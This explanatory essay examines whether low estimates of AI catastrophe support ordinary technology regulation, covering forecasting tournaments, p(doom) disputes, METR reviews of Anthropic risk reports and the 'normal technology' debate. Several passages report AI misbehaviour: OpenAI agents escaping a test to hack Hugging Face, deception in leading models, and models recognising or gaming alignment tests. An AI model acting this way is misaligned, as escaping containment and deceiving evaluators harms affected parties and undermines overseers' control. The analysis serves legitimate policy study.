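# Low AI catastrophe estimates and the case for ordinary technology regulation

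## What does it mean to say that low estimates call for ordinary regulation?

Governments regulate most dangerous technologies through existing laws and bodies. Aviation authorities oversee aircraft, medicines agencies oversee drugs, and courts hear claims from people hurt by faulty products. Some writers and many governments hold that artificial intelligence (AI) should be regulated in the same way. One argument for this is that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. A public dispute arose in September 2026 over how unlikely it is and whether anyone can know.

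On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger qualified his estimate, TheWrap reported. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but he fears that AI systems that improve their own successors will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, also warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as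 Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported.

Critics attacked the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that epidemiologists arguing about COVID could reason from earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, while nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has himself put the odds at 10 to 20 per cent, partly agrees. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The computer scientist Cal Newport made a different complaint in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denying that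 Anthropic and OpenAI can build superintelligence at all.

Newport's reply implies that the danger Hubinger fears is small, while Gold's implies only that nobody knows how large it is. People draw similar policy conclusions from both replies, but by quite different reasoning.

### What an estimate states

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control. P(doom) is informal shorthand for one person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. All the figures in the September dispute are subjective probabilities, which means they are people's judgements and were not computed from past frequencies or an agreed model. Comparing two of them requires knowing the event, time horizon and conditions that each refers to.

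The event being estimated varies more than the lists of famous people's numbers suggest. By "doom", some people mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10 to 25 per cent. But the 25 per cent that Amodei gave Axios was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures from Hinton that may not conflict: a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and "more than 50%" for "the existential threat", with no date.

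Conditions can move a number further still. Bensinger and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction *if* researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. That is a conditional claim. To get from it to a probability by some date T, one multiplies:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(superintelligence by T) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence)

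Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, such as terrorists using weaker AI, someone who gives superintelligence a 5 per cent chance of existing by 2040, and a 90 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, would put the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 4.5 per cent. So a person can report a small number and still think superintelligence would very likely cause catastrophe if it arrived.

An estimate also depends on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. Estimates of asteroid risk can leave human action out, as a reader observed in a comment under AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If astronomers expected to deflect every asteroid, the estimated risk would be close to zero, but the asteroids would still need deflecting. For AI there is no clear baseline without human action, because companies make their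 systems controllable partly in order to sell them. A forecaster's low number is therefore no argument against strict rules if she gave it because she expects governments to impose them.

The risk implied by an estimate also depends on its time horizon. If the danger were the same every year, a 1 per cent chance over the 74 years to 2100 would come to about 1 in 7,400 a year, and a 1 per cent chance over ten years to about 1 in 1,000. Carried on to 2100, the ten-year rate would add up to roughly 7 per cent. The constant rate is assumed only for comparison (Hubinger, for one, thinks the danger is low now and will rise). Even without that assumption, anyone who gives 1 per cent within ten years must give at least 1 per cent by 2100, while the reverse does not hold. The shorter horizon also leaves governments less time to learn and change course. Horizons are easy to misstate. Shendruk's article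 quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as "by 2030", which assigns the same probability to less than half the time.

A low estimate here means a probability below about 5 per cent that AI will cause a catastrophe by a stated date. For example, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.

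### The policies

Ordinary technology regulation means the kinds of rules governments already apply to other technologies, such as product safety law, liability, incident reporting and oversight by sector regulators. If a kettle catches fire, its maker may have to recall the model and pay for the damage. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists and the best-known advocates of treating AI as a "normal" technology, want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do. They made that case in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), after hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

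In a review on Jotwell, a legal scholar explains "normal" by comparing AI to electricity and the internet. On this reading, AI may transform society, but the usual institutions can still control it.

Under sector-based regulation, the body already responsible for a field regulates the use of AI in that field. The medical device regulator oversees a program that reads chest X-rays, and the financial regulator oversees one that scores loan applications. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of small drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly.

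Resilience is a society's capacity to limit harm and recover when something goes wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that when internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, defenders paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at patching it, rather than restricting access to computers. A similar measure in biology would be screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the buyer had an AI's advice. RAND, an American research institute, compares resilience to civil defence and to preparations against terrorism after 2001. Resilience does not mean leaving the law as it stands, because much of it would need new funding and legislation. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has so far done little.

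Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A similar everyday rule requires quarries to get a licence before buying explosives. The main examples in AI are export controls on advanced chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Nonproliferation measures vary in severity, and the argument for ordinary regulation is directed at the severe ones. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three features of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts on harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen, it burdens someone other than the person who would do the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, such as by emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Among American policies in 2026, the White House's voluntary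 framework is mild. It can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. In June the Commerce Department went much further and forced Anthropic to take two models offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced shortly before the September dispute, would permanently forbid the development of superintelligence and pause work on advanced models until a federal regulator had set safety rules. As an act of Congress it would not bypass the normal process, but it fully has the other two features.

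### The argument and its three versions

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe is low.
2. Only a high risk justifies severe restrictions.
3. Ordinary rules suffice for a low risk.
4. Therefore governments should regulate AI with ordinary rules.

The evidence for premise 1 consists of low *probabilities*, but "risk" in the usual technical sense also includes the size of the loss. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula, R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. When everyone alive is exposed, a small H can still produce a large R. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if researchers could cut the chance of extinction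 by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. A defender of the argument can restate all the premises in terms of probability alone, but premises 2 and 3 then become much less obvious.

People who favour ordinary rules do not all rely on this argument, though. At least three positions end in roughly the same policy.

**The risk is low.** Newport's claim that the leading companies cannot build superintelligence supports this view, as do the superforecasters' numbers if one trusts them. This is the argument numbered above, and new evidence could undermine it. If the companies turn out to be able to build superintelligence, premise 1 and the conclusion both lose their support.

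Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the AI as Normal Technology essay on probabilities that nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from AI well enough to justify restriction. An insurer can price car accidents from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate asteroid strikes from a physical model and thousands of small impacts. There is no such record or model for extinction from AI. A forecaster's good record on elections does not help much, since nobody can check whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

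None of this means that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk would require governments to raise spending on the problem by orders of magnitude and consider measures as harsh as stopping AI development, if the figure were credible. So two of the most prominent advocates of ordinary regulation reject premise 2, at least if "high" means well above 1 per cent. Another reader replied under the same essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a view about legitimate government, and somebody who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else may well put the burden on the companies.

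**Ordinary rules are best whatever the risk.** The technologist Ramez Naam comes close to this view in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), which argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that spreading AI widely reduces it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure, because when many applications run on a few models, one flaw exposes them all. Benthall argues that if someone can engineer a virus that kills everyone, the world needs stronger public health institutions and liability rules against making one, with or without AI.

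A person could share Hubinger's estimate and still take this third view, because it depends on the prediction that severe restrictions would fail or backfire, not on low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor hold it only with reservations, since the size of the risk does matter to them. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they grant that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence, and that open model releases, which they favour, might make such a system harder to control.

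### The tolerance objection

Safety regulators for nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries reject risks of mass death far smaller than 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of AI catastrophe is therefore too high by the standards of the ordinary regulation that such low estimates are said to justify.

If "low" means below 5 per cent, the objection is to premise 2. Premise 1 may be true, but severe restrictions do not require a high probability, since regulators ground aircraft and shut down reactors at probabilities well under 5 per cent. If "low" means "low enough to accept", the objection applies to premise 1 instead, and the conclusion is equally in doubt. Journalists quickly made the comparison in September. Axios remarked that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

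A related objection to premise 3 is that ordinary rules may not reduce the risk enough. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, arguing that other measures may reduce the risk "but not to an acceptable level". That contributor thinks extinction could be more likely than not, but the objection could also apply to a 1 per cent risk if ordinary rules left most of it in place.

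Someone who thinks the risk is impossible to estimate will reply to the tolerance objection that there is no trustworthy 1 per cent figure to compare with regulators' limits. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because an aircraft maker that could not say how safe its aircraft was would not get permission to fly it. The tolerance objection has much less force against Naam, because if restricting AI makes a catastrophe more likely, a society that tolerates less risk has more reason not to restrict it.

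## How low are the low estimates, and what are they based on?

The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, superforecasters and AI experts gave probabilities, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and the organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the tournament's numbers, but in the AI as Normal Technology essay on probabilities they consider it the best attempt to forecast such risks.

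Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that someone who expects the others to think carefully can best predict them by thinking carefully too. In some earlier trials, such as one on the effects of COVID policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it relies on careful thought bringing people closer to the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that careful thought does so here, because there is so little evidence.

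The estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

Both medians count as low estimates, though the experts' is about eight times the superforecasters'. But a quarter of the experts did not think the risk was low, giving 12 per cent or more. All these figures are for extinction alone, so anyone who gives 0.38 per cent must give at least that for AI catastrophe in the wider sense, and could consistently give much more.

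A follow-up study brought together people at the two ends of the range, but months of argument changed few minds. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports estimates of 0.1 per cent for a "skeptics" group and 25 per cent for a "concerned" group, a 250-fold difference.

Lohn's brief, published in May 2026, still quotes the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent from 2022. Forecasters on newer panels, unlike those on the first, know the published medians, and people who earn rewards for matching one another have a reason to stay near them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that later estimates might converge for this reason alone. In surveys of AI researchers, those who choose to answer may differ from those who do not, an objection critics have raised to the AI Impacts Survey on Progress in AI.

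Individual estimates in 2026 are at least as scattered. Gowers writes that a 30 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme view in some circles. Until recently he worried more about climate change, and he now calls himself far too uncertain to urge any position on others. Since 2022, the evidence about AI has changed more than the estimates have, and it bears on some of the reasons for low estimates much more than on others.

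### Why some people give low numbers

One reason is that large changes usually take a long time. According to Lohn, this mattered a lot to the sceptics in the follow-up study, while the concerned group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay develops the point about slow change. A hospital or a power company that adopts a new technology has to test it, retrain its staff and reorganise their work. This can take years, and people can find and fix many faults along the way. The argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research long before the public sees it.

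People also decide what AI systems may do. A bank can require an employee to approve large payments, and a company can withdraw a model that misbehaves. Such controls make a catastrophe less likely as long as they work. But they can fail even when the developer is watching for trouble, as they did when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into Hugging Face.

Killing everyone would also be physically difficult. People live on remote islands and in polar stations, and some spend months at sea in submarines. A virus or a war that killed most of humanity would probably leave survivors. This is a good reason to assign a lower probability to extinction than to other disasters, and it may hold even if AI becomes very capable. It is a much weaker argument against a disaster that kills a third of humanity, and it doesn't apply to a permanent loss of control in which nobody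 dies.

Gowers used to rely on another argument, that an AI would have to *want* to kill people and AI systems do not have wants. He now classes it among the arguments that people new to the subject think of and that have well-known answers. The usual answer is that a chess program takes its opponent's queen whether or not it wants anything.

The sceptics in the follow-up study also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 17 per cent overall. Someone who gives each 30 per cent arrives at 0.24 per cent. So two people can disagree moderately about every step and reach totals that differ by a factor of 70. The calculation supports the sceptics only if there is a single route to catastrophe, because each additional route adds to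 the total.

Finally, many sceptics doubt that AI can do open-ended research, in which nobody has specified the task and no test can grade the answer. If AI can only solve problems that people have set up for it, human researchers will continue to limit how fast it improves, and the self-improvement that Hubinger fears will stay slow. Evidence from 2026 tests this reason for low estimates more directly than any other.

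### Faster progress in 2026

From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

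Part of the evidence is a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The stated confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR judged that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it is.

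METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the increase. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase by October 2026, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, the staff put the speed-up in their own work at about 12 times, but that figure does not measure AI's share of the increase. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon rather than two days may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may produce nothing useful.

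Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's public statements had also lagged behind its private ones. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

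In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is himself alarmed about AI, notes that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process Hubinger fears.) He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures, a short and noisy record, and got AI leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

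This evidence weakens the claim that AI cannot contribute much to AI research, but it does not settle the doubt about open-ended work, because METR's finding is about tasks that someone can specify and grade. A laboratory could use AI to solve ten times as many of those tasks and still not know what to try next.

How far such evidence should move a low estimate depends on why it was low. The earlier formula multiplies the probability of superintelligence by some date by the probability of catastrophe if it arrives. Suppose Ann and Ben both put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Ann thinks superintelligence is 76 per cent likely by then, but that it would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Ben thinks superintelligence is only 1 per cent likely by then, but that it would have a 38 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both become certain that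 superintelligence will arrive by 2100, Ann's estimate rises only to 0.5 per cent, while Ben's rises to 38 per cent. We can't tell from the tournament's median how many of the superforecasters reasoned like Ben.

### Estimates that rest on weak models

Companies and outside evaluators also call the risk from AI "low", but they usually mean the risk from particular existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment in its models is low because the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit most kinds of harm.

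METR reviewed that argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the reviewers were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

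A low estimate that relies on models being weak loses its support if AI companies succeed in making them more capable, which they are spending billions of dollars to do. A family that keeps a tiger cub is in a similar position. The cub may be affectionate and the door may be locked, but the family is safe mostly because the cub is small, and that protection disappears as it grows, even if nobody makes a mistake. The risk from more capable models would not necessarily be high, since better alignment and stronger safeguards could replace the old protection, but somebody has to show that they have.

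METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also found the risk low, partly because of the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's newest models. That finding could not cover the stronger models of 2026, so the risk had to be assessed again. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The limitations the company lists for its assessment include the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

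It is also becoming harder to tell when a model stops being weak. Models now score so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are also improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. A company can also cross a warning threshold without knowing it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

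It is therefore uncertain how long such an assessment stays valid. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over a few months, because the science of loss of control has barely begun and companies may simply have trained their models to do well on alignment tests. A "low" rating in a company report covers present models, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, so the two do not contradict each other.

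### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept neither Hubinger's figure nor the superforecasters'. In their 2024 essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or showing a record of good judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

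The set of similar events is called a reference class. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether companies can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. They grant that the problem is one of degree. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 looked unique, yet forecasters could compare it with other failed negotiations or with other countries leaving international agreements. Extinction from AI has much less in common with any recorded event.

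Theory is no better a basis for these estimates. Some researchers have estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by assuming that it matches that of a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and even if it were right, we could infer nothing from it about loss of control. The written explanations from the tournament relied on familiar speculation. Some participants imagined that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, while others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

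A forecaster's good record on elections may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that ordinary scores barely reflect how good a forecaster is at very small probabilities. They imagine two people, F and G, who forecast a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is plainly better, but it takes a very long time for the difference to show in their scores.

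The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so scores closer to zero are better. An event with a true probability of 0.1 per cent doesn't happen in 999 cases out of 1,000, and in those cases F scores −0.001 and G scores −0.010. In the one case where it happens, F scores −6.9 and G scores −4.6. F's average score on such a question is therefore about 0.007 higher. But only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1 per cent, and F and G give the same answers on all the others. Averaged over every question, F's lead is of the order of ε², or about 0.0001, where ε is G's floor of 0.01.

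Luck moves the scores by far more than F's lead. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average score after N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). After a million questions this is about 0.0003, three times F's lead. After a hundred million it is about 0.00003, small enough for the lead to stand out. The number of questions needed grows as 1/ε⁴. The Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, needs even more questions, about a trillion, because it shrinks F's lead to the order of ε³.

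These figures depend heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast *different* events, so one of them may score better just because of which questions they get. In a tournament everyone can answer the same questions, and most of that luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about a hundred thousand shared questions would be enough to tell F from G, and only about a thousand of those would concern events with a probability below 1 per cent. An organiser could therefore detect G's overestimation using only those thousand questions. G's forecasts would imply that about ten of the events would happen, and only about five would. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimation undetectable. Still, answering a thousand such questions would be a heavy burden for any forecaster, and success with them might not carry over to AI.

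Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0 per cent for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to lean upwards. This last point is weaker than the others, because a forecaster torn evenly between one in a million and 1 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 per cent, which is also the right figure for calculating expected losses. Because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might estimate too low. A reader who wants to know how large the risk is needs to consider those reasons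 too, particularly after a year in which AI research sped up more than METR's evaluators had expected.

Forecasters reply that words are vaguer than numbers. One person may use "negligible" for one chance in a million and another for one in fifty. Forecasters add that governments already have to judge dangers with hardly any precedent, such as the risk that a war will turn nuclear. Numbers also show how opinion changes. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated the chance that it would invade before 2023. Their estimate was 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion.

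That episode shows that forecasters can handle unusual political events, but they had many earlier invasions to learn from, and the answer came within weeks. The forecasters' better reply is that some questions about AI also have early answers, such as when a model will pass a given test. If someone is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI, others have a reason to discount her confidence that it will stay weak. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts but warn that the questions can be too narrow to mean much. When they wrote, Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined parity as performance in graduate exams, but they thought one could infer little from it about AI's effects on the world.

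### Stating ignorance separately

Lohn proposes to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask them how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence positively supports a star only to the degree 1/6. And since only two sides are known to be blank, as many as four might have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6.

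In the branch of mathematics that Lohn draws on, known as Dempster–Shafer theory, the 1/6 is called Belief and the 4/6 is called Plausibility. An expert's view becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = 1 − N, probability = C / (C + N).

The same probability can reflect very different states of knowledge. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance (I = 0) gives a 25 per cent probability, and so does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, who has almost no evidence either way. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could both have a Belief in catastrophe of 0.0005, despite the 250-fold gap between their probabilities. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe.

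A superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent could mean C = 0.0038 and N = 0.9962, in which case she is claiming strong evidence that AI will not kill everyone. It could also mean C = 0.00038, N = 0.09962 and I = 0.9, in which case she has little evidence of any kind and the Plausibility of extinction is about 90 per cent. Only the first reading gives much reassurance, and the tournament's figures do not show which one its participants had in mind.

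The method has its own problems, most of which Lohn admits. Experts would have to guess C and N, just as they now guess probabilities, and they have had less practice at it. The results also depend on how an analyst treats what the experts leave unsaid. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is treated as ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and the Plausibility is 1, because neither expert has given any reason to expect no catastrophe. If the rest is treated as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule for combining the two views puts both Belief and Plausibility at 0.042. Another rule, which counts disagreement between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

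Accounting for ignorance separately does not necessarily favour a relaxed policy. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of evidence as a reason against restrictions, but Lohn expects that it may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action".

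## Why do the "normal technology" writers prefer resilience to restrictions on development?

In the last two parts of their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ignorance about AI's risks counts against restricting its development. Nobody knows, they say, whether AI could catastrophically escape human control. They hold that a government should not restrict people on the basis of contested beliefs, and that its policies should still do some good if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. They think most ways of making society better at absorbing harm satisfy both principles, while limits on who may build powerful AI satisfy neither and would be very hard to enforce.

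### A "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true level is zero and that further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the 2 per cent reflected only imprecise measurement, and better measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10 per cent estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, and more observation won't reduce that uncertainty much.

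Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk may be zero because of how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources, including those people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important, because a system has to behave sensibly in many small jobs before anyone trusts it with a large one. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

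The obvious difficulty for resilience is an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Their argument also assumes that an AI gains control of important systems only when somebody gives it that control, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while they were still being tested.

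Other critics reject the category itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, the writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues point out that an all-knowing observer would put the chance of nuclear war at 0 or 100 per cent, just as with the asteroid. Ordinary forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more.

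Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research can settle some questions and not others, whatever an all-knowing observer would think. But a risk that is speculative in their sense need not be small. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the true risk of AI catastrophe is zero and a 50 per cent chance that it is 4 per cent. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 2 per cent. David's is also 2 per cent, but he is sure that the risk is exactly that. Carla has more reason than David to pay for research before restricting anything, if the research can finish before the danger arrives. If it can't, she has as much reason to worry as he does.

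### Legitimacy and robustness

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people subject to them. Requiring a licence to develop certain AI models stops some people from doing what they want, so the government owes them a reason that doesn't depend on one camp's beliefs about superintelligence. But it can fund better defences without forbidding anything.

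Narayanan and Kapoor see the fight over California's AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as evidence that people care whether the state has legitimate grounds for restricting AI development. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests. Others were scholars, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of them thought the state was exceeding its authority because its reasons convinced only people who already shared the bill's premises.

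The principle is harder to apply than it looks, because reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI development is safe enough to continue. A catastrophe would affect billions of people who never agreed to the risk. Anyone who uses the principle to oppose licensing AI companies therefore needs a further reason why it doesn't also count against letting those companies impose that risk on everyone else.

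Narayanan and Kapoor accept restrictions in fields where people broadly agree on what harm looks like. They expect the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices to keep slowing risky uses of AI in medicine. They also approve of the automatic trading halts that followed the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part. They object to restricting AI in general when the main justification is a disputed forecast.

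Their other test, robustness, is that a policy should remain helpful, or at least harmless, if its key assumptions prove wrong. They think this matters because defences against one future can make another worse. If an uncontrollable superintelligence is coming, having only a few developers helps because governments can watch them closely. If AI remains a tool, the main dangers come from the people who use it, such as terrorists, authoritarian governments and companies that exploit their workers, and concentrating AI among a few developers would make some of those dangers worse. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can find a compromise between concentrating AI and spreading it out. They would rather start with measures that help in both futures, such as making companies disclose more.

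### The case against nonproliferation

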